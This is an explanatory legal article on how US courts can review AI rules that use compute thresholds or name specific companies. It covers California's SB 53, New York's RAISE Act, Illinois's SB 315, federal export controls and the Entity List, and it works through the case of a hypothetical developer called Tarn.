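# Compute Thresholds and Named-Company Rules in AI Regulation: What Courts Can Review

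## Two ways for a law to pick out AI developers, and the questions a court asks first

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually aim at a handful of developers, and lawmakers have two main ways to pick them out. A compute threshold places legal duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. A named-entity rule applies to companies that a statute or an official list identifies by name. Governments have used both, sometimes within one law, and companies have gone to court over them. How much a judge can examine depends partly on which of the two the government chose, and at least as much on who in the government made the rule.

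In January, an imaginary developer called Tarn plans to train a language model on 40,000 specialised chips, each of which performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second in sustained use. A law in its home state imposes reporting duties on the developer of any model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train. Tarn's lawyers can work out for themselves whether the law applies. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run will pass the threshold on its twenty-ninth day. Tarn, like any rival with the same plans, can stop before then or file the reports.

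In June a government department publishes a list of companies from which federal agencies may not buy, and Tarn is on it. Tarn's model has not changed, and the rival with an identical model is not on the list. Tarn could not have calculated in January that this would happen. Training a smaller model will not help, because the listing rests on an official's view of Tarn itself, perhaps of its owners or its conduct. Tarn stays on the list until the department changes its mind or a court intervenes. Unlike in January, though, there is now a decision about Tarn that its lawyers can challenge, with a date, a responsible official and usually some reasons.

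### Why lawmakers count operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, and a model's training compute is the number of these steps used to train it. People often confuse this total with the speed of the machines, which engineers measure in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Some proposals for international agreements limit both quantities. One proposal described in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP and machines faster than 10^19 FLOP/s, and would require a licence or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP. A limit above which training is forbidden is called a compute cap. Four proposals in that survey specify caps, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The rules governments have adopted are mostly thresholds, above which a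 developer may still train if it meets certain duties.

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, which nobody can measure until the model exists. They can estimate its training compute beforehand. Compute is a usable stand-in for capability because of scaling laws, under which the error in a model's predictions falls smoothly as compute, training data and model size grow together. Skill at practical tasks also rises, but in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance improved sharply. Training at the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could manage such training runs, and only once or twice a year.

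However, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A rule based on compute can therefore fail to serve its purpose. By one estimate for image classifiers and language models, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute roughly every nine months. Developers can also deliberately stay below a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, works best as an easy first filter for developers who deserve a closer look.

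Counting compute is also less mechanical than Tarn's multiplication suggests. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. A court may one day have to decide whether a run that fails and restarts from a checkpoint should count twice. Compute is verifiable in principle, as defenders of thresholds say, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

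### Four designs behind two labels

Public debate tends to run together four different designs.

A model threshold attaches duties to a model once its training compute passes a set number. The earliest working example was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. For general-purpose models, training compute was the only test. These figures were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

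A second condition can widen or narrow a threshold's reach, as two versions of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrate. The May 2024 version also covered any model that developers could expect to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024, so better algorithms would have widened its reach. The final version covered only models that exceeded 10^26 FLOP *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so cheaper computing would have narrowed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted thresholds.

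Entity-based criteria test the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. They count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and anyone in the industry could guess most of the names. Still, the wording names no company, and a firm enters or leaves the group depending on its own spending.

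In a designation, an official applies general standards to one company or model and decides that the rule covers it. Tarn's June listing is a designation. The EU AI Act also allows designation, letting the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk after weighing seven criteria, including its number of parameters and users. The Act separately presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have the capabilities that make them a systemic risk.

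Finally, a legislature can name a company in a statute, as Congress did with ByteDance and TikTok in 2024. A court reviews this very differently from a designation by an official, though the two look much alike to the company. The court can check a designation against the standards the official was supposed to apply, but it can check Congress's own decision only against the Constitution.

### Why it matters who made the rule

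Legislatures, agencies and presidents can all use these designs, though not with equal ease. A compute threshold can appear in a statute, in a presidential order such as Executive Order 14110, or in an agency regulation of the kind that order told the Commerce Department to write. A spending test could appear in any of the three. Presidents and agencies also name companies, as President Trump did in a 2020 order against TikTok. Agencies make most designations, though Congress sometimes gives the decision to the president. A legislature that designates a company itself has in effect named it in a statute.

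Suppose Tarn objects that 10^26 is the wrong number. If Congress chose it, that objection alone would fail in court. Most challenges to federal rules are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that governs how agencies act and how judges review them, but the APA does not cover Congress. Tarn would have to show that the law that set the number violates the Constitution. If the Commerce Department chose the number, Tarn can argue that the department had no power to set it, skipped a required procedure or gave no adequate reason.

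If the president made the choice, most of those arguments are again unavailable. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives because the Commerce Department assigned 922,819 overseas military personnel to their home states in the census. The justices held that the department's report was not a final act, since the president could still order changes, and that the APA does not cover the president, whom its text never mentions. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) concerned the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The challengers argued that the president had approved recommendations that officials reached through unlawful procedures. The Court treated this as a claim about a statute, not the Constitution, and refused to review a choice that Congress had left to the president's discretion.

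Under these rulings, courts can still hear constitutional claims against presidential orders, and they sometimes check whether a president stayed within a statute, but they do not review the president's reasoning. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 case on entry restrictions, the Court confirmed that the president had made the finding that the immigration statute required but, as *Constraining the Statutory President* explains, did not ask whether the finding was reasonable. An agency that issued the same order would have had to defend its reasoning.

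Whether a legislature or an agency sets the number also determines how easily it can change. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. Amending a statute is usually harder. American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s relied on a speed threshold that ordinary commercial machines soon overtook, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Under SB 1047's final text, a state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027 onward, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor.

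### What a US court asks, in order

Before a federal judge considers the merits of a rule, the company challenging it must get past several preliminary questions, and Tarn could lose on any of them. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) sets out these questions.

Tarn needs a cause of action, meaning a law that entitles it to sue. Some statutes contain their own. Otherwise, the APA gives a general right of action to anyone aggrieved by a "final agency action" who has no other adequate remedy in court. The APA also waives the government's immunity from suit, but not for money damages, so Tarn could ask a judge to undo the listing but could not use the APA to recover the value of lost contracts. Outside the APA, courts can still hear a narrow set of claims that an official acted with no legal authority at all.

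Congress may have barred review by statute. Courts strongly presume that it did not and look for "clear and convincing evidence" that it meant to, and they require an even plainer statement before they accept that it barred review of constitutional claims. The APA also excludes review of decisions that Congress committed to an agency's discretion, where the statute is so open-ended that a court has "no law to apply". An agency's refusal to enforce a rule usually falls into this category, so a court would probably not hear a campaign group that wanted the government to pursue Tarn for ignoring the threshold.

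The act must also be final. As the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body on procedure, quotes the test from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) in *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, a final act marks the "consummation" of the agency's decisionmaking and determines rights or obligations, or has legal consequences. In *Bennett*, irrigation districts and ranchers challenged a wildlife agency's opinion that called for minimum water levels to protect two species of fish. The opinion was final because it changed the legal terms on which another agency could run the irrigation project. A draft list or a critical press release about Tarn probably would not be final. *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes Co.* (2016), in which peat miners contested an official ruling that their land contained federally protected waters, is a closer parallel to a designation. The Court held that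 the ruling was final even though the Corps could revise it later.

Standing is the claimant's right to bring the case. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) requires a claimant to show a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, that the challenged act caused it, and that a favourable judgment would probably remedy it. The conservationists in that case lost because two of their members had only vague hopes of returning to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see endangered animals. Under the same opinion, there is "ordinarily little question" about injury or remedy when the claimant is "an object of the action". A company on a list is plainly such an object, and so is a developer whose planned training run exceeds a threshold. A rival or a safety group that objects to how the government treats Tarn would find it much harder to establish standing.

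A claimant with standing can still sue too early, before the dispute is ripe. Under *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), a judge weighs whether the issues are fit for decision and what hardship a delay would cause. A challenge to a rule that forces companies to change their conduct now or risk serious penalties is normally ripe, so Tarn does not have to break a binding threshold rule to challenge it. By contrast, in *National Park Hospitality Assn. v. Department of Interior* (2003), the Court found no sufficient hardship in a general policy statement that did not change the day-to-day business of park concessioners.

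The judge reaches the standard of review only after settling these questions. An agency's policy choices get arbitrary-and-capricious review, usually under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The agency must have examined the relevant data, considered the important aspects of the problem and explained how the facts led to its choice. Judges look only at the reasons the agency itself gave, and they may not substitute their own policy. If the Commerce Department set a line at 10^26 FLOP, it would have to explain the figure and answer serious comments, such as the objection that compute used after training makes the figure a poor guide. Courts are sometimes especially deferential to an agency's scientific predictions. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they have owed agencies no deference on the meaning of a statute, so a department that sets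 a threshold without clear permission from Congress runs a real risk of losing in court. When an agency loses because its explanation was inadequate, the court typically invalidates the decision or remands it, and on remand the agency may reach the same result with better reasons.

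## California, New York and Illinois: compute thresholds written into statutes

Three American states now apply a compute threshold to AI developers, and in each the legislature set the figure. A company challenging the threshold must therefore rely on the US Constitution or federal law. Such challenges are weakest against the threshold itself and stronger against some of the duties it triggers.

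California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to all three laws, and much of their wording is identical.

### Who falls under the laws

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The New York and Illinois definitions match California's. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force.

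The count includes pre-training and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from a score on each attempt.

Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. California defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's original RAISE Act instead covered developers that had spent more than $5 million in compute on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature replaced this with California's revenue test.

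Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. It may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evade control.

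Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must summarise those assessments in their transparency reports and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
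| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of costs | Every year, with a share of costs |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who recommends new definitions | Department of Technology | Office that administers the Act | Emergency Management Agency |

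Each state's attorney general enforces its law through a civil action. The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has duties but faces no fine under these clauses for ignoring them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

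The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. After notice and a hearing, the office that administers the Act can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day without one. The office will also publish a list of the companies that have filed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) already names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register. The list resembles a named-entity rule, but companies get onto it by applying the statute's tests to themselves, and the text does not let the office refuse a filing on safety grounds.

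All three legislatures kept control of the thresholds. SB 53 leaves out the agency power to change them that was in the vetoed SB 1047. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The New York and Illinois agencies can also only recommend changes, but New York's office can make rules to implement the Act and consider extra reporting requirements. A company could challenge such a rule in state court under Article 78 of New York's civil practice law, which allows judges to ask whether an agency exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily.

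### A model that crosses the line after pre-training

Tarn, the imaginary developer with 40,000 chips, can perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Suppose it ends pre-training after 25 days, at 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold. It then uses the same chips for ten days of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which add 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The model crosses the threshold on the fourth day of this later training and finishes at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

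Tarn may have become a frontier developer much sooner. The California and New York definitions include a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power. If Tarn planned all 35 days in advance, it fell under those laws on the first day. The Illinois definition leaves out the words about intention, so it is less clear when Tarn would have fallen under that law.

If Tarn had revenue of $510 million last year, it is a large frontier developer with the full set of duties, and a $1 million penalty would be about 0.2% of its revenue. If it had $490 million, it has to publish the short report and report incidents, but it needs no framework. If it had $490 million and a parent company that controls it had $20 million of its own, the two figures count together and Tarn is a large developer. The test uses only revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grew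 from $490 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 2028.

### Suing before the state enforces the law

Tarn can challenge a state threshold before breaking it, as it could a federal one, if it sues the right defendant. Private parties generally cannot sue a state in federal court, but *Ex parte Young* (1908) lets them sue a state official to stop the enforcement of an unconstitutional law. Minnesota had set railway rates and backed them with penalties so heavy that no railway could safely test the law by disobeying it. The Supreme Court allowed a suit to stop the state's attorney general, Edward Young, from enforcing a law that the challengers said was unconstitutional. The official must have some connection with enforcement, which is easy to show here because the statutes name the attorney general. *Ex parte Young* does not cover claims that state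 officials broke state law, which belong in state court.

A claimant also needs standing. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), an anti-abortion group wanted to put up a billboard attacking Congressman Steve Driehaus, but Ohio had a law against false statements in campaigns. The Court held that the group could sue before any prosecution because it intended to do something that the Constitution arguably protected and the law arguably prohibited, and it faced a credible threat of enforcement. Tarn would have to state, for example, that it wants to release a model without publishing its risk assessments.

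Elon Musk's xAI has already passed this test against another California law. AB 2013, which has no compute threshold, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge found standing partly because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against the company.

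The version of Tarn with $490 million in revenue will struggle to show a credible threat of enforcement if the attorney general cannot fine it under the penalty clause, unless the state could enforce the duties through a more general statute. Companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds therefore have the best access to federal court.

### Arguments against the number

Tarn might argue that the threshold violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it treats Tarn differently from a rival whose equally dangerous model took only 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. But courts apply rational-basis review to ordinary economic rules, upholding a law if any conceivable legitimate reason supports the distinction it draws. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), operators of small cable systems challenged a federal law that required a local franchise for systems linking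 separately owned buildings but exempted those linking buildings under common ownership. The Supreme Court upheld the distinction, holding that the government needed no evidence for it and calling the exact position of such a line "virtually unreviewable".

California's legislators wrote their reasons into the statute, though they did not have to. They wanted to follow the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also conceded that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The equal protection argument against the law is very weak, and this concession does not strengthen it, because a legislature may deal with one part of a problem and leave the rest for later.

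A challenge to a compute threshold would be stronger if a court saw the threshold as a burden on speech. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the state taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a handful of publishers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax under the First Amendment. But the tax applied only to the press, and Minnesota could have raised the money in other ways, so it is not obvious that the ruling would extend to AI developers.

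The way the statutes count compute is more open to challenge. A law that gives people no fair notice of what it requires is void for vagueness under the Due Process Clause. The three statutes count compute used for reinforcement learning, but do not specify whether that includes generating the attempts the model learns from or only updating the model. Suppose Tarn spent eight of its ten days of later training generating attempts and the other two updating the model. Its total is 1.2 × 10^26 if generating attempts counts, but 9.3 × 10^25 if it does not, in which case Tarn is not a frontier developer. The statutes also do not explain when a modification is "material", or whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must add the compute used to train the original.

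Even so, a judge would probably not strike down the threshold. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a licence requirement for shops selling items "designed or marketed" for use with illegal drugs. It said that economic regulation faces a less strict vagueness test because businesses can study the law in advance and ask for clarification. It also tolerates more vagueness where the penalties are civil, as they are here. A developer at 5 × 10^26 FLOP cannot rely on the uncertainty that others face, because its model is a frontier model on any reading. Vagueness would most help a company close to the threshold defend against a penalty, and a court could resolve the matter by choosing one interpretation.

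### The duty to publish

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient with rules that require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. Release dates and supported languages almost certainly qualify, but it is much less certain that a summary of catastrophic risks does.

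Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, would help a developer. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court upheld an injunction against a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The reports were confidential, but the court held that the state was making companies give opinions on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and deal with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Tarn could argue that how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon is at least as contested.

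California can reasonably answer that those earlier laws pushed companies to restrict what users could read and post, whereas SB 53 deals with physical harm, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers also describe their own procedures in their own words, and according to the statute's findings, the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The objection is still the most serious constitutional argument against the three laws, but it threatens the risk summaries and frameworks more than the threshold or the short reports.

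Companies have had mixed results in challenging other state disclosure laws. On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction against AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law. xAI had argued that the law was too vague, compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. The judge found that xAI had not shown in enough detail that its datasets were trade secrets, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records a brief supporting transparency that the institute filed with the Ninth Circuit in July. A trade-secret claim would be harder to bring against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

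Companies have had more success challenging laws that dictate a message. A federal judge blocked a Colorado law on social media warnings in November 2025, and the trade group NetChoice has since sued California and New York over similar rules (The Straits Times, *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*, 2026). None of the three frontier AI laws requires a developer to publish a message written by the state.

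### Interstate commerce and federal law

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate trade, states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate commerce excessively. The three statutes apply the same tests to developers wherever they are based, which leaves the argument that they impose an excessive burden. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states. The Supreme Court refused to strike down the ban merely because it changed how farmers elsewhere worked.

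A developer could still argue that a law reaches activity with no connection to the state. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit may help the law survive a legal challenge. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that neither the California nor the Illinois law specifies how much activity in the state is needed, although Illinois's registration duty covers only work or deployment there. A company that trains a model in Texas and never offers it to Californians would have a fair case against SB 53, but a company with users in California would have a weak one.

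Federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, but Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety statute that could do so. President Trump tried to limit state rules with an executive order of 11 December 2025, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The planned grounds include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations, according to a department memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. But Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) points out that the order and the task force cannot displace state law by themselves. The department must win in court like any other claimant, though states have no immunity from a federal suit.

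As of early December 2026, neither the Justice Department nor any developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The department did join xAI's challenge to Colorado's SB 24-205, which requires developers of AI used in decisions such as hiring to guard against discrimination. xAI sued in April under the First Amendment and the dormant Commerce Clause, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The department argued that the law itself discriminates by race and sex because it exempts efforts to increase diversity. Courts examine distinctions by race and sex far more strictly than thresholds set in FLOP or dollars, so this argument would not help against the three frontier laws.

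Preemption is therefore a weak argument at present, but Congress could make it decisive. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft, released in June 2026, that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". If it passed, a developer could ask a judge to stop enforcement without claiming a constitutional right of its own. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three laws also let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, which makes a conflict less likely.

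### What an injunction would cover

If Tarn persuaded a federal judge in California that the risk summary requirement is unconstitutional, the judge would order the attorney general not to enforce it. The short reports, the incident reports and the threshold would remain, because SB 53 has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down one part.

The order would also probably protect only Tarn. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts likely lack the power to block a government policy for everyone, and that an injunction should go no further than needed to give the claimants complete relief. The case concerned a presidential order, but the Court relied on the general powers that Congress gave federal courts in 1789, which are the same when the defendant is a state official. To be protected, Tarn's rivals would have to sue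 for themselves or belong to a trade association that had sued on its members' behalf. A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal trial judges in California, which would make the rivals' cases there easy, but the attorneys general of New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their own states' laws.

If a higher court later reversed a preliminary injunction, California might seek penalties for the reports that Tarn had not published while the injunction was in force. The Supreme Court left open in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) whether a state may do that.

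## US export controls: a compute threshold and a company list with almost no judicial review

The federal government has used compute thresholds too, but the executive branch set them without a vote in Congress. Executive Order 14110 made developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and in January 2025 a Commerce Department rule restricted exports of closed models above the same figure. Neither is still in force. Commerce also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies, and anyone supplying them with controlled American goods or technology needs a licence. The export rule and the list both rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and a clause in that Act keeps nearly all challenges to either out of court.

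### Two thresholds and the statutes behind them

President Biden based the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. It lets the president demand information from businesses, by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, when the government needs it to administer the Act. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* recounts that the order was meant for models that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or escape human control. A developer above the 10^26 threshold had to tell Commerce how it protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and how the model had performed in safety tests. In September 2024 Commerce proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order before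 the rule was finished. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise commercial software, but no court ever ruled on that objection.

The January 2025 rule used a different power, the authority ECRA gives the government to control exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, treated model weights as technology. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule, set worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Tarn had trained such a model, it would have needed a licence to hand the weights to a company headquartered in India, but not to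 one in Britain or another of 18 favoured countries. BIS exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the control would have loosened as open models improved.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the published regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear during that time which parts still applied. BIS formally removed the weight control on 19 November 2026.

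### How a company gets onto the Entity List, and off it

The End-User Review Committee decides which foreign companies to add to the list. Its members are the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The regulations allow the committee to add a company if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. The committee gives the company no hearing beforehand. BIS publishes the name in the *Federal Register* with a short reason.

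BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, to the Entity List in January 2025, along with several related companies. BIS said in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that it listed them because they had advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. It did not mention any amount of compute.

A listed company may ask the committee in writing to remove it, giving its reasons, and under the regulations the committee's answer is the final agency decision on the request. Removal is much harder than listing because the committee adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, according to the rule that added Zhipu, which BIS (2025) published on 16 January. When all five departments take part, three can list a company, but removing it requires all five to agree. The committee did remove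 one Chinese entity in November 2025 after reviewing additional information, according to BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025).

### What Congress took away

Section 4821 of ECRA, *Administrative procedure* (U.S. Code, 2024), exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from most of the APA. This includes section 553, which requires agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments, and sections 701 to 706, which let harmed companies sue and require courts to set aside arbitrary decisions. The main exception is for civil penalties, which Commerce may impose only after a formal hearing. Section 4821 does not distinguish between general rules and decisions about one company, so it covers both compute thresholds and Entity List entries.

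The Defense Production Act also has an exclusion, but a much narrower one. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, regulations issued under that Act are exempt from the APA's procedural sections, 551 to 559, but not from its sections on court review. The Defense Production Act itself requires the agency to publish a regulation, allow at least 30 days for comment and answer the comments in writing, though the agency can postpone these steps for a temporary rule in an emergency. Until 1992, the Act's functions were exempt from almost the whole APA.

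If Commerce had completed its reporting rule under the Defense Production Act, Tarn could therefore have challenged the 10^26 figure in the usual way, as arbitrary or beyond the department's powers. It could not have challenged the same figure that way in the president's order, because the APA does not cover the president, or in the diffusion rule, because of section 4821.

### A Hail Mary pass

Companies can still argue that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Changji Esquel, which runs a cotton-spinning mill in Xinjiang, brought the main case testing this argument against the Entity List. Commerce listed the company in July 2020 for using the forced labour of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The company denied this, asked unsuccessfully to be removed from the list, and sued.

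Changji's case was stronger than most. ECRA requires Commerce to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy "pursuant to" a particular subsection of the Act, which mentions weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different subsection, about the general purposes of export controls. Changji argued that Congress had therefore specified the list's purposes, and that forced labour was not among them.

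The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this claim in July 2022. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) set out three conditions for such a claim: any bar on review must be implied and not express, there must be no other way to raise the point, and the agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Section 4821 expressly excludes APA review, which seems to fail the first condition, but the court instead based its decision on the lack of a clear prohibition. The Act allows Commerce to take "any other action" that is necessary to carry out the Act's purposes and not otherwise prohibited, and nothing in it forbids listing companies for human rights abuses.

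Changji's lawyers had a good textual argument, and in an ordinary case it might have won. But the court said that showing an ordinary mistake in reading a statute was not enough to win this one. It relied on a ruling from the same month, in which FedEx had challenged the department's view that a carrier can be liable for unknowingly helping an illegal export. Judge Millett (2022) held for the court in that case that the demanding standard applies even where Congress has withdrawn only APA review. The judges in *Changji* also deferred to the executive on foreign affairs, and compared the claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

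The ruling on facts matters more for companies that say BIS listed the wrong firm. Changji argued that BIS lacked the "specific and articulable facts" that its own regulation requires for a listing. The court doubted whether breaking a regulation could ever count as acting *ultra vires*. Even if it could, the court said, judges in an *ultra vires* case may not examine how well the evidence supports a listing or how well the agency explained it, because that would restore the review Congress had removed.

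The Supreme Court has since been equally strict. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowning company challenged a licence for storing spent nuclear fuel, though they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding. The Court refused to let them use an *ultra vires* claim to get around the limits on review, and repeated the football comparison.

### Claims under the Constitution

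Section 4821 does not mention the Constitution, so it probably leaves constitutional claims open. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims even though the statute left dismissals to the agency's discretion. Changji had also alleged a violation of the Due Process Clause, which guarantees fair procedure, but did not rely on that claim when it asked for an injunction. The appeals court therefore did not decide whether companies are entitled to a hearing before or after listing.

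The most encouraging precedent for a listed company is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (D.C. Circuit, 2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, the court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. The ruling did not give Ralls a right to keep the wind farms.

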